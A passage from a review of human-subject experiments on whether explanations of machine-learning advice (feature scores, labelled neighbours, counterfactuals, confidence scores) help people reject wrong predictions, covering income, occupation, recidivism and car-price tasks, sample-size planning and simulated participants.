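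If labelled neighbours beat feature scores, people may find cases easier to reason about than numbers, or they may simply have benefited from seeing the model's errors. Withholding the labels helps separate these possibilities, which call for different designs. If the benefit comes from the labels, a bank could keep its feature scores and add a line saying that the model was wrong about both of the most similar past applicants.

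Based on the counts published by Chen, Liao and colleagues, the labels seem to matter a lot. Across their two tasks, the model had been wrong about both neighbours in 23 of the 78 cases where wrong advice appeared with neighbours, and in none of the 130 cases with right advice. A single wrong neighbour, as in Dana's explanation, did not help identify wrong advice, because it appeared in 28 percent of cases whether the advice was right or wrong.

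When both neighbours were wrong, people reached the right answer in 20 of the 23 cases. They did so in only 14 of the other 55 cases with wrong advice (25 percent), compared with 16 of 78 (21 percent) when they saw feature scores. So unless both neighbours were wrong, neighbours were hardly better than feature scores at protecting people from wrong advice. People probably did better when both neighbours were wrong partly because those cases were easier, since their first answers had been right in 15 of those 23 cases and only 23 of the other 55. The counts also come from just 26 people, so they are suggestive at best.

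However, leaving out the labels may defeat the purpose of showing neighbours. Someone checking whether a house is overpriced looks at what similar houses sold for, and a list of those houses without their prices would be of little use to her. So a poor result for unlabelled neighbours is weak evidence against labelled ones.

Removing the labels also probably doesn't make the information equal. Similar SHAP highlighting suggests that the model used similar features in the three images, but a person may still learn different things from a highlighted image than from two photographs. Casolin and colleagues report that Morrison and colleagues, who also used bird images, chose not to compare their two formats directly because of this problem. Casolin and colleagues also gave participants a reference picture of each species, so an observant person could often work out a neighbour's species without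 a label. A participant could not work out income this way, because Dana's neighbours look much the same whether they earn $45,000 or $55,000.

An experiment can separate the format from the labels by varying both:

| | Without the model's record | With the model's record |
|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | Dana's scores | Dana's scores and the line "The model was wrong about one of the two most similar people" |
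| Nearest neighbours | Two similar profiles | Two similar profiles with predicted and true incomes |

If people discriminate better in both cells of the right-hand column, the model's record explains the improvement. If they discriminate better in both cells of the bottom row, the cases explain it. If only labelled neighbours help, people need the record and the cases together. Someone choosing a format for real use should give most weight to the results for the labelled version, since they have no reason to hide the outcomes. A researcher needs the full design to support the claim that people reason better with cases than with scores.

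The presentation of an explanation matters as well as its content. Spillner and colleagues showed local feature contributions as highlighting, bar charts or text. Compared with participants who got no explanation, those who saw highlighting took 1.9 times as long over their final answers, those who saw bar charts took 3.2 times as long, and those who read text took 4.0 times as long. Among participants without experience of AI, those who read the text switched to the AI's answer in 76.7 percent of disagreements when the AI was right and 73.3 percent when it was wrong. The text seems to have persuaded them without helping them to judge the advice. If an experiment compares a paragraph about neighbouring examples with a small chart of feature scores, people might accept the advice more often with the paragraph merely because it is longer.

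### How many people

Suppose that people accept 40 percent of wrong advice without an explanation, and that a format is expected to reduce this to 30 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall at the 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² = 353

independent decisions about wrong advice. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of success, which is called the power of the test.

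Decisions by the same person are not independent, because some people are more trusting than others. If each person makes m such decisions and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the required number of decisions is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With six decisions per person and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. Each group then needs 706 decisions, or about 118 people. A study with an advice-only group and two explanation formats would need about 354 people.

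Other choices change the number:

| Aim | People per group |
|---|---|
| Detect a fall from 40 to 30 percent, with 6 wrong recommendations per person | 118 |
| The same, with 12 wrong recommendations per person | 95 |
| The same fall among cases where the first answer was right (60 percent of the 6) | 150 |
| Detect a 10-point increase in the gap between acceptance of right and wrong advice, with 10 right and 6 wrong recommendations per person | 200 |

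Doubling the number of errors reduces the required sample by only 23 people per group, because each further answer from the same person adds less information. The last row, which is the most relevant to discrimination, assumes that both groups accept 75 percent of right advice and that a person's acceptance of right advice is unrelated to their acceptance of wrong advice. In practice, trusting people tend to accept more of both, which would somewhat reduce the number of people needed.

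Many experiments are smaller than this. Casolin and colleagues had 274 participants in four groups, or about 68 per group. Given how much individual RSR scores varied in their data, a study of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 13 points between neighbours and no explanation. It could easily miss a smaller but still useful effect.

### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute

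Trust ratings are easy to collect and often show clear differences between formats. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) studied 127 people who used a simulated app that predicts whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. One group saw counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units of alcohol rather than 4. Another saw causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he had drunk 4 units. A control group was told only that he was over the limit.

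The counterfactual group gave the app an average trust score of 26.15, compared with 20.21 for the causal group. The control group's score of 23.12 did not differ significantly from either. So it is not clear whether counterfactuals raised trust, causal explanations lowered it, or both.

Participants had to predict the app's decisions. The counterfactual group was right 63.6 percent of the time, the causal group 61.4 percent and the control group 59.0 percent. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was significant. People trusted the app much more with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, but did not show a significantly better understanding of it.

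The experiment also could not show whether the additional trust was justified. Warren and colleagues counted an answer as correct when it matched the app's decision, so participants never had wrong advice to reject. This method is reasonable for studying understanding, but predicting a system's output is only a proxy for deciding whether to follow it.

### Simulated participants

Adequate experiments need hundreds of people, so researchers may want to use language models instead. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested 14 multimodal models, which process images as well as text, on adaptations of five human studies. To study reliance, they rebuilt the tasks of Chen, Liao and colleagues and asked each model to judge cases without advice, with advice plus feature scores, and with advice plus labelled neighbours. They then ranked these conditions by the models' accuracy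 and compared that ranking with the human one.

On the income task, the average rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. All 14 models had positive correlations, but only eight had 95 percent intervals entirely above zero. The biography task was less informative because the models did so well without advice that explanations could not help much.

A correlation of 0.67 is less impressive when there are only three conditions to rank, because half of all possible orders give a positive correlation. Four models reproduced the human order exactly. Nine scored 0.5, which means they swapped two neighbouring conditions and may have ranked the wrong one first. The human order is also uncertain, because people's accuracy with feature scores was within a percentage point of their accuracy with no AI.

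More importantly, the test did not measure appropriate reliance. It ranked conditions by overall accuracy, which can rise even if people get no better at telling good advice from bad, and it had no advice-only condition. A model that matched the human ranking perfectly might still mispredict whether an explanation helps people reject bad advice.

Simulated and human participants will probably also differ. A language model processes the whole explanation every time, while most people in Spillner and colleagues' experiment missed an instruction hidden in an explanation. Repeated answers from one model may not vary the way different people's answers do, so researchers can't use them to estimate the within-person correlation needed to plan a sample.

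Kenny and colleagues suggest using simulations to choose which formats to test on people first. They do not propose replacing user tests, and their results would not justify it. The simulations may help least when two formats perform similarly. Across four of their five studies, models were more likely to rank two conditions in the same order as the human results when the difference between the conditions was large.

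## Recidivism prediction

Recidivism means committing another offence after an earlier one. Courts in the United States often use statistical tools to estimate the risk of recidivism, for example when a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. A third of American counties use them for that decision, according to *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023).

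Recidivism prediction suits experiments on reliance because public data show which past defendants reoffended, so researchers know when a model's prediction was wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* lists two 2021 experiments, by Liu and colleagues and by Alufaisan and colleagues, that used feature importance to explain recidivism predictions. Wang and Yin, and later Ibrahim and colleagues, compared feature attribution with other explanation formats.

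### A familiar task and an unfamiliar one

In 2021, Wang and Yin ran the same comparison on two tasks, with a machine-learning model as the adviser. In one, 782 participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 participants predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. They chose the tasks to differ in how much people knew about them, and 83 percent of participants in a pilot study reported knowing more about recidivism.

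Each participant saw either the model's prediction alone or the prediction with one of four explanations: global feature importance, local feature contribution, nearest neighbours or a counterfactual. Participants judged each of 32 cases twice, before and after seeing the advice. The model's confidence was high for some cases and low for others.

Wang and Yin tested whether each format did three things:

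- **Understanding:** Did people understand the model better? An exit survey asked questions with correct answers and also asked people how well they thought they understood it.
- **Awareness of uncertainty:** Did people recognise when the model was unsure?
- **Trust calibration:** Did people trust the model when it deserved trust, and distrust it when it didn't?

Only the third test is directly about appropriate reliance. Someone can learn which features a model uses without learning when it goes wrong. The second test is relevant if the model makes more mistakes when its confidence is low, but an explanation could pass it just by giving clues about that confidence.

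On recidivism prediction, Wang and Yin found that local feature contribution passed more of these three tests than the other formats. Counterfactuals did not seem to improve trust calibration, although many researchers had expected them to work well because they resemble how people explain decisions to each other. On forest cover prediction, many of the formats passed none of the tests.

This is roughly what the theorem of Chen, Feng and colleagues would predict, since an explanation computed from the model alone can help only people who know something about the task. Most people have some idea of how a long criminal record affects the chance of another offence, so they can object if a feature score shows that the model gave enormous weight to a defendant's single old conviction. But most don't know how altitude affects the chance of finding spruce, so they have no grounds to object to a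 large score for altitude.

The experiment is limited evidence for the role of knowledge. The two tasks differ in many other ways, and Wang and Yin relied on how much people *thought* they knew, which may not match how well they can predict reoffending. The forest experiment was also smaller. If its five groups were of equal size, each had about 112 people, compared with 156 in the recidivism experiment, so standard errors would be about 18 percent larger and real effects easier to miss. Finding a significant effect on one task but not the other also does not show that the effects differ. A direct test would compare experts and novices on the same cases.

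A later extension, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022), reports three experiments and adds a more complex model. Such a model is a harder case for feature contributions, because a short list of scores leaves out more of what the model does. Feature contributions still met more of the tests than the other formats when people knew more about the task. Many formats again met none of the tests when people knew little about it.

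Researchers have since cited Wang and Yin's work both as evidence that feature explanations improve calibration and as evidence that they increase over-reliance. The two claims depend on different measures. Wang and Yin divide their results on trust into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust, which correspond roughly to appropriate reliance, over-reliance and under-reliance. A claim of better calibration depends on appropriate trust, while a claim of more over-reliance depends on overtrust. Both can rise at once, as in these invented results for 32 decisions:

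| Condition | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Appropriate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 8 of 24 | 4 of 8 | 20 of 32 |
| Local feature contribution | 4 of 24 | 6 of 8 | 22 of 32 |

Appropriate decisions rise from 63 to 69 percent because undertrust falls by four cases while overtrust rises by two. But d′ falls from 0.43 to 0.29, so meeting the trust-calibration test does not show that a format helped people tell right advice from wrong.

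### Feature scores against counterfactuals

Ibrahim and colleagues compared two explanation formats in more detail, testing two versions of each. The AI advice came from a gradient-boosted classifier, which combines many small decision trees. They trained it on records that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016 while investigating COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used by American courts. The model used six features: age, prior convictions, juvenile felony charges, juvenile misdemeanour charges, the type of the current offence, and whether it was a felony or a misdemeanour.

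The model was not very accurate. Given one defendant who reoffended and one who did not, it ranked the first as riskier 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its accuracy was comparable to that of the tools courts use.

The 559 participants were online workers in the United States. Each saw 30 defendants and rated each one's risk of committing another crime before trial from 0 to 10. There were six groups. One saw only the defendant's profile and a second also saw the model's score. The other four saw the profile, the score and an explanation:

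- **Complete feature attribution:** two lists, in order of importance, of the features that raised and lowered the defendant's score, calculated with SHAP.
- **Selective feature attribution:** only the most important feature from each list.
- **Diverse counterfactuals:** three altered profiles that would have moved the defendant across the line between low or medium risk (5 or below) and high risk. A program called DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) generated them at random and could change any of the six features.
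- **Selective counterfactuals:** the same, except that DiCE could change only age, prior convictions and whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour.

Ibrahim and colleagues did not simply count right and wrong answers, because participants gave a degree of risk. They treated each rating as a probability f and gave it a score of

1 − (f − o)²

where o is 1 if the defendant reoffended and 0 if not. A rating of 7 out of 10 therefore scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 for someone who reoffended and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 for someone who did not. They then averaged these scores for each group and calculated its gain:

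gain = (group's score − no-AI group's score) / (model's score − no-AI group's score)

A gain of 0 means the group did no better than people without the AI, and a gain of 1 means it did as well as the model.

| Group | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Complete feature attribution | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Selective feature attribution | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
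| Selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.38 |

The model scored 0.80, and the gains imply that the no-AI group scored about 0.71. All four explanation groups did significantly better than the no-AI group, but none did significantly better than the advice-only group. All five groups that saw the model's advice did significantly worse than the model.

The differences in gain look larger than they are because the gap between the model and unaided people was only about 0.09. The highest and lowest gains in the table differ by less than 0.02 on the original scale. Ibrahim and colleagues don't report that any format was significantly worse than advice alone, so the lower gains with explanations could be due to chance.

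The original scores are also unimpressive. Someone who rated every defendant 5 out of 10 would score 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, regardless of who reoffended. People with the model and an explanation scored about the same, and people without the model scored lower. Confident mistakes lower the score sharply, and many participants probably gave ratings that were too extreme.

Participants found most of the explanations moderately useful, with an average rating of 3.21 out of 5. Selective counterfactuals got only 2.85. But within each group, people who found the explanations more useful did not make significantly better predictions.

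Some complaints about the counterfactuals concerned the examples DiCE had produced. One participant began to ignore them because they involved very high numbers of convictions, unrelated crimes or extreme differences in age. Someone trying to decide whether a 24-year-old with two convictions is dangerous learns little from hearing that a 70-year-old with none would be low risk. A method that searched for the smallest change needed to alter the prediction might have produced more useful counterfactuals. Another complaint, which would apply to counterfactuals of any quality, was that they showed how the model could have decided differently but not why it decided as it did.

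### Performance on the model's errors

One result seems to favour counterfactuals. Ibrahim and colleagues separately analysed cases where the model gave a high score to someone who did not reoffend (a false positive) or a low score to someone who did (a false negative). Only the diverse counterfactual group did significantly better than the advice-only group on these cases.

This could mean that diverse counterfactuals helped people notice errors. But people would also do better on the model's errors if they just gave the model less weight in every case. Ibrahim and colleagues have a measure of this weight, which they call influence:

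influence = (participant's rating − average no-AI rating) / (model's score − average no-AI rating)

For example, if people without the AI rate a defendant 5 on average, the model's score is 8, and a participant answers 6.8, the influence is (6.8 − 5) / (8 − 5) = 0.6. An influence of 0 means the model made no difference, and 1 means the participant adopted its score.

Suppose eight of ten such defendants reoffend. The model's high score is then correct for those eight and a false positive for the other two. The table shows how participants would perform at different levels of influence.

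| Influence of the model | Score when the model is right | Score when it is wrong | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 in every case | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 in every case | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 when right, 0.4 when wrong | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The second and third rows show the same improvement on the model's errors. People's overall score falls in the second row, where they are more sceptical of all the model's advice, and rises in the third, where they are more sceptical only when the model is wrong.

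The diverse counterfactual group looks more like the second row. It did better on the model's errors, but its overall score was 0.75, compared with 0.76 for advice only, so it probably did worse where the model was right.

This argument is not conclusive. The overall difference is small, and the analysis of errors was adjusted for the participants' backgrounds and the defendants' features, while the overall averages were not. People might have become both more sceptical in general and slightly better at spotting errors. Testing this would require the average influence for each group, separately for right and wrong predictions. Ibrahim and colleagues calculated influence for individual predictions but do not report these averages.

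Guo and colleagues divide losses into reliance loss and discrimination loss to answer this kind of question, but their method requires each person's answer from before they saw the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues used a one-step workflow, so they had only the average answers of a different group.

The improvement could also be due to chance. The study compared four explanation groups with the advice-only group, and each comparison had a 5 percent chance of a false positive if no format had any effect. If the four tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 19 percent. The paper reports the result only as p < 0.05, which is weak evidence when only one of the four comparisons was significant.

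Some of the other apparent successes could also be due to chance. Participants' ratings of the model's accuracy were significantly related to its actual accuracy on their cases only in the diverse counterfactual group. Their ratings of its fairness were significantly related to its actual fairness only in the complete feature attribution group. These were two significant results among 20 tests of whether people could judge themselves and the model, or adjust to its fairness, and we should expect about one by chance.

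Five further tests gave more consistent results. In all five groups, the model had more influence on participants for whom it happened to be more accurate. This included the group that received only advice, so the effect did not require explanations.

It is also unclear how many of the model's errors anyone could have spotted. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their model was well calibrated, so about 80 percent of the defendants with a risk score of 8 should reoffend. The other 20 percent count as false positives, but their scores were not necessarily wrong. To tell these people apart from the rest, a participant would need information that the model didn't use, and the only such information in the profiles was race and gender.

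The other three formats did not improve performance when the AI was wrong, which leads Ibrahim and colleagues to suggest that some explanations could make wrong predictions seem legitimate. That is possible, but the result doesn't show it. An explanation that made wrong predictions more credible should have made people do worse on those cases than they did with advice alone, but none of the three formats differed significantly from advice alone.

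### Departures from the model by race

Courts normally exclude race from risk tools, and Ibrahim and colleagues excluded it from their model. They still showed race to participants because judges would know it.

In all five groups that saw the model's score, participants adjusted it downwards more for black defendants than for white defendants. The gap between the two average adjustments was smallest with advice only, at 0.15 points on the ten-point scale, and largest with diverse counterfactuals, at 0.59. The gap was significant in every group, but the paper does not report a test of whether 0.59 differs significantly from 0.15.

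At least one participant assumed that the model would reflect systemic racism and so tended to lower its scores for African-American defendants. Another thought that the model had given different scores to people who differed only in race. It could not have done so, because race was not one of its inputs, although inputs such as prior convictions can still reflect unequal policing.

Why counterfactuals would widen the gap is unclear, but they may give people who already want to depart from a score a reason to do so. One participant reported usually lowering the rating when the counterfactual showed that a defendant was close to the age at which the model would have given a lower score. If people look for such reasons more often when they suspect the model of bias, their adjustments will differ by race.

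This might also explain part of the improvement on the model's errors. For 72 percent of participants, the model's false positive rate was at least as high for black defendants as for white ones. If most of them saw a higher rate for black defendants, participants would correct many false positives by lowering every black defendant's score, without recognising individual errors. This would also lower the scores of black defendants who did reoffend.

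Lower scores for black defendants did not clearly make participants' predictions fairer. Ibrahim and colleagues found that no explanation format significantly reduced the difference between participants' false positive rates for black and white defendants, compared with advice only.

### How judges responded to counterfactuals

The participants in these experiments were not judges, who have legal training and experience of real defendants. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight sitting state judges with an average of 16.4 years on the bench. All worked in districts that used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that scores a defendant's risk of a new arrest and of failing to appear in court. The scores are based on nine facts about the defendant's age, charge and record. Each jurisdiction sets its own table for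 converting the scores into a recommendation, which can range from release without conditions to detention.

The judges thought aloud while considering invented defendants modelled on real cases from a county in Iowa. They first made a decision with the PSA's recommendation. They then saw counterfactuals, each changing a single fact that made the recommendation stricter or more lenient, and could revise their decision. For example, a counterfactual might show what the PSA would recommend if the defendant had missed one court date instead of two.

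At first, the judges generally took the counterfactuals for new facts about the defendant. One thought that the defendant now had only one missed court date. Several were puzzled to see changes that pointed towards both stricter and more lenient conditions, which would make no sense if all the changes had really happened. Yacoby and colleagues warn that a judge who made this mistake in court might detain someone because of a conviction that existed only in the explanation.

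Once the judges understood that the changes were hypothetical, they generally ignored them. They thought their job was to decide about the defendant in front of them, and that an imaginary defendant with a different record was irrelevant. One said the counterfactuals would only make him "more firmly convinced I was right."

After seeing this with the first four judges, Yacoby and colleagues gave the other four more training. They explained what counterfactuals were, suggested ways to use them, and asked the judges to explain them back. Nearly all the judges could explain them well, but they still misread the counterfactuals while working on the cases and then disregarded them. So a brief comprehension check before an experiment may not show that people will understand an explanation when they have to use it.

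Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training was part of the problem. Lawyers are used to asking whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had acted differently, but they do not usually ask what would have happened if the defendant had been a person with a different past. The PSA's counterfactuals described such a person and were meant to show how sensitive the tool was, which the judges mostly did not consider.

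A simpler reason may also be that the judges gave the PSA's recommendations too little weight to bother studying explanations of them. Many cared more about the details of the case than about the PSA's scores, and one claimed never to look at its recommendations when making decisions in court. The judges had also already made a decision before they saw the counterfactuals, and people are often reluctant to change their minds.

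The study tested only counterfactual explanations, so it can't show whether judges would do better with feature scores or similar past cases. Feature scores might make more sense to judges because they concern the defendant's actual record, but the judges might have ignored those too. We also can't tell whether ignoring the counterfactuals was a mistake, because the defendants were invented and there were no true outcomes to check the recommendations against.

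One judge did see possible uses for counterfactuals. If changing one fact would move the recommendation from a monthly phone call to electronic monitoring, the judge would wonder why the PSA was so sensitive and might reconsider the decision. The judge could also imagine using a counterfactual to decide what to ask about in a live hearing. For instance, if an old missed court date had made the recommendation stricter, the lawyers could explain what had happened and whether the defendant's life had changed since.

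## Income, occupation and house-price prediction

Most people have some idea of what jobs pay and what houses cost. If explanations help only people who know something about the task, as the theorem of Chen, Feng and colleagues implies, explanations should have a fair chance of helping people estimate incomes and house prices.

### Feature scores against labelled neighbours

In 2023, Chen, Liao and colleagues gave half of their 26 participants the income task that Dana's profile is based on. The other half read online biographies and chose each person's profession from five options: psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. The AI in each task was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. After five practice cases with feedback, participants judged 16 cases alone and then again with the AI's advice. Eight cases came with LIME scores and eight with two labelled neighbours,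 and the advice was wrong in three cases of each set. The LIME scores appeared as a bar chart in the income task and as coloured highlighting on the words of each biography.

The last two columns below come from adding up the counts that Chen, Liao and colleagues published.

| Task | Condition | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | No AI | 61.1% | 73% | 41% |
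| Income | LIME | 60.6% | 86% | 18% |
| Income | Neighbours | 71.1% | 91% | 38% |
| Biography | No AI | 60.0% | 68% | 47% |
| Biography | LIME | 64.4% | 89% | 23% |
| Biography | Neighbours | 71.2% | 85% | 49% |

When the AI was right, people did better with either LIME or neighbouring examples than they did alone. When it was wrong, they did much worse than alone with LIME, but about as well as alone with neighbouring examples. The AI was right in 62.5 percent of these cases, so people shown neighbouring examples achieved complementary performance on both tasks.

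They did not reach this accuracy by copying the neighbours' true labels, because that strategy would have scored only 63 percent on income and 60 percent on biographies.

The statistical evidence is weak. Compared with no AI, the gain in overall accuracy with neighbours had a p-value of 0.07 on income and 0.04 on biographies. LIME's effect on overall accuracy was far from significant. Chen, Liao and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and ask readers to look at the trends rather than the p-values. The study had no advice-only condition, so comparing neighbours with LIME is more useful than comparing either with no AI.

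The income task allows a rough version of that comparison because it has only two possible answers, so anyone who answers wrongly after wrong advice has accepted that advice. People accepted 86 percent of right advice and 82 percent of wrong advice with LIME (d′ = 0.17), compared with 91 and 62 percent with neighbours (d′ = 1.03). The difference is about two standard errors if we treat every decision as independent. People's unaided answers would have given a d′ of 0.39, so with LIME they distinguished right advice from wrong less well than they would have by ignoring the AI.

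The next table shows how often the final answer was right, depending on the first answer and the advice.

| First answer | Advice | Income, LIME | Income, neighbours | Biography, LIME | Biography, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 12 of 17 | 12 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 14 of 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 of 14 | 9 of 18 | 7 of 17 | 15 of 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 of 25 | 6 of 21 | 2 of 22 | 4 of 19 |
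| Right | Right | 44 of 48 | 47 of 47 | 45 of 47 | 41 of 41 |

The first row gives RAIR and the second gives RSR. On biographies, neighbours raised RSR from 41 to 75 percent but lowered RAIR from 72 to 58 percent. On income, neither ratio changed much. People still got 11 more income cases right with neighbours than with LIME, but in 8 of those 11 the person and the AI had agreed at first, and RAIR and RSR don't count such cases. With neighbours, people sometimes noticed a mistake that they shared with the AI, and they never changed a right answer that they shared with it.

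### Three kinds of intuition

Participants thought aloud while they worked with the AI. Chen, Liao and colleagues sorted the remarks without knowing which decisions were correct, and found that people drew on three kinds of intuition when they rejected advice. The researchers use "intuition" to mean any belief or rule of thumb that a person brings to the task.

One kind is a hunch about the answer itself. A participant ignored the AI's prediction for a truck driver because truckers who haul private goods can earn a lot. People with a strong hunch sometimes decided without looking at the explanation. Those with a weak hunch studied the explanation more closely and usually accepted the advice if they found nothing wrong.

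LIME seems to have interfered with these hunches, especially in the biography task, where the highlighting covered the text. One participant described scanning the pink and blue words instead of reading. Neighbours left the case itself unmarked, so people could form a view before looking at them. In the income task, people with LIME switched from a right answer to follow wrong advice eight times. In five of those instances, they said they had little idea of the answer and deferred to the AI.

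People also have intuitions about which features matter, how much, and in what combination. One participant noticed that the model had picked up "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct", which they took to mean that teaching was not the person's main job. With LIME, people compared the model's weights with their own beliefs, but few people know exactly how much occupation should count relative to age. Some rejected correct advice because of a minor disagreement with one weight, even though they had agreed with the advice when working alone. Others followed wrong advice even though they found the highlighted words meaningless.

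When people saw neighbours, they could judge whether this person was really like those two, which was easier. They also learned from the comparison. One participant rejected the prediction "teacher" because the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, as did those of its two neighbours, both professors. People learned this way more often from biographies than from income profiles, probably because a text contains clues that nobody has listed in advance.

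The third kind of intuition is about the AI's limitations. When the model had got both neighbours wrong, this was an obvious warning, and people usually acted on it. Chen, Liao and colleagues suggest that Wang and Yin ranked the two formats the other way round because they showed only neighbours that the model had classified correctly.

LIME scores could also warn that the advice might be wrong, because positive and negative scores that nearly cancel out indicate a close call. Chen, Liao and colleagues flagged cases where the difference between the sums of the positive and negative scores fell below the 25th percentile. By their counts, the flag applied to 41 of the 78 cases with wrong advice (53 percent) and 23 of the 130 with right advice (18 percent). It covered more of the AI's errors than the warning from two misclassified neighbours, which appeared in 23 of the 78, but it also raised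 false alarms.

People made almost no use of the balance of the scores. When the advice was wrong, they gave the right answer in 9 of the 41 flagged cases (22 percent) and 7 of the 37 others (19 percent). Hardly anyone mentioned the balance while thinking aloud, which may explain why. LIME therefore failed at least partly because it didn't show people information that it already contained.

### How far to trust these results

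Chen, Liao and colleagues recruited participants through Twitter and the message boards of a large technology company. Almost three-quarters had graduate degrees, and the same share either used machine-learning tools often or considered themselves experts. Such people may be unusually quick to see what two misclassified neighbours imply. But they should also be better than most at reading feature scores, so LIME might do no better with the general public.

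Thinking aloud probably made participants pay more attention than they would at work. This makes it harder to blame over-reliance on laziness, because participants who talked through LIME explanations still answered incorrectly in about four in five cases where the AI's advice was wrong. However, they did not think aloud when they worked without the AI, so some of the improvement with the AI could come from talking through the case.

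Each person also saw only three cases of wrong advice per format, so a single decision changes their acceptance rate for wrong advice by 33 points. By chance, the neighbour format also had some advantage, since participants working alone had been right on 38 of the 78 wrong-advice cases later shown with neighbours and on 31 of the 78 later shown with LIME.

Chen, Liao and colleagues expected neighbours to be particularly useful to people who knew little about the task, because people can see that the AI was wrong twice without knowing anything about pay. The five weakest participants improved from 43.8 percent alone to 52.5 percent with neighbours. But people chosen for a low score tend to do better the next time anyway, and these five would have scored 62.5 percent by accepting all of the AI's advice.

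Participants' preferences did not indicate which type of explanation they did better with. Eleven preferred feature scores, ten preferred neighbours and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred feature scores had done better with neighbours.

### Telling people how confident the model is

If people overlook the uncertainty in a set of feature scores, a designer could state it directly. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) compared showing feature scores with stating the uncertainty on an income task, using a classifier they trained on 1994 US census data. Online workers earned a small bonus for each correct answer and lost money for each mistake. After 20 practice cases, each person judged 40 profiles, answering alone first and then choosing between their own answer and the AI's.

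Half of the 72 participants in the first experiment saw a confidence score, which showed how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy checked that these scores matched the model's real accuracy. They also drew equal numbers of cases from five levels of confidence between 50 and 100 percent, which lowered the model's accuracy from its usual 84 percent to 75 percent in the experiment. Participants were right 65 percent of the time on their own.

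People switched to the AI's answer considerably more often when its confidence was above 80 percent if they could see the confidence score, but were about equally willing to switch at every confidence level if they couldn't. The interaction between showing the score and the confidence level was significant (p < 0.001). The pattern held even for people who had to decide whether to delegate without seeing the AI's prediction.

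But their accuracy did not improve. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy point out that the cases the model found hard were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. Suppose someone disagrees with the AI on 3 of the 16 cases where it is most confident, and switches to its answer on one more of them because of the confidence score. If the AI is right nine times out of ten in such cases, she gains 0.8 of a right answer on average, or 2 percentage points over 40 cases. She disagrees more often on the least certain cases, but the AI is right only slightly more than half the time there, so switching makes little difference. A gain of 2 points would be very hard to detect with 36 people in each group.

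In their second experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy showed nine new participants a SHAP chart instead of the confidence score. They compared this group with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that had seen only the prediction and one that had also seen the confidence score. The SHAP group switched about as often as the prediction-only group (p = 0.66) and significantly less often than the confidence-score group. Its switching rate was also roughly the same whether the model's confidence was very high or close to chance.

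Readers could have worked out the model's confidence by adding up the bars in the chart, but Zhang, Liao and Bellamy suspect that people instead judged whether the top features seemed sensible. In two of the uncertain cases they reproduce, the main reason for predicting a high income was that the person was married. That reason would seem just as plausible if the model were nearly certain.

Nine people are far too few to show that SHAP has no effect. They also took part separately from the groups they were compared with. Everyone in both experiments saw a column showing how many people out of 10 with each attribute earned over $50,000, which already gave some of the same information as a feature score. The contrast with the confidence score is more convincing than the lack of an effect from SHAP, because the confidence score produced a clear pattern in a group of the same size.

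The experiment measured whether people's use of the AI followed its confidence. This is related to discrimination between right and wrong advice, since confident predictions are more often right, but Zhang, Liao and Bellamy did not report acceptance of each separately. A confidence score also can't help people detect errors the model makes confidently.

Le and colleagues (2023) used counterfactuals to explain the confidence score itself. In Dana's case, the explanation might be that the model's confidence in its prediction would be higher if she worked 45 hours a week. They measured understanding and trust, so their work doesn't show whether people become better at rejecting wrong advice.

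### Feature scores for car prices

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues ran a much larger test of feature scores and included the advice-only group that Chen, Liao and colleagues lacked. In March 2025, 200 online participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. All of them saw the advice of a random forest, and 102 also saw SHAP scores. The model was normally 98 percent accurate, so Matschak and colleagues altered some of its inputs to make it right only half the time.

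For each person, the researchers counted switches from a wrong first answer to right advice and from a right first answer to wrong advice. These counts are needed to calculate RAIR and RSR, which measure how well people discriminate between right and wrong advice. The ratios also require the number of opportunities people had for each kind of switch, which the researchers did not report.

On average, people made 0.60 helpful switches and 1.00 harmful ones, so the advice lowered their scores by about 0.4 right answers out of 12. This is unsurprising because the advice was right half the time, which is no better than random guessing on a question with two answers. Participants could benefit from it only if something helped them recognise its errors.

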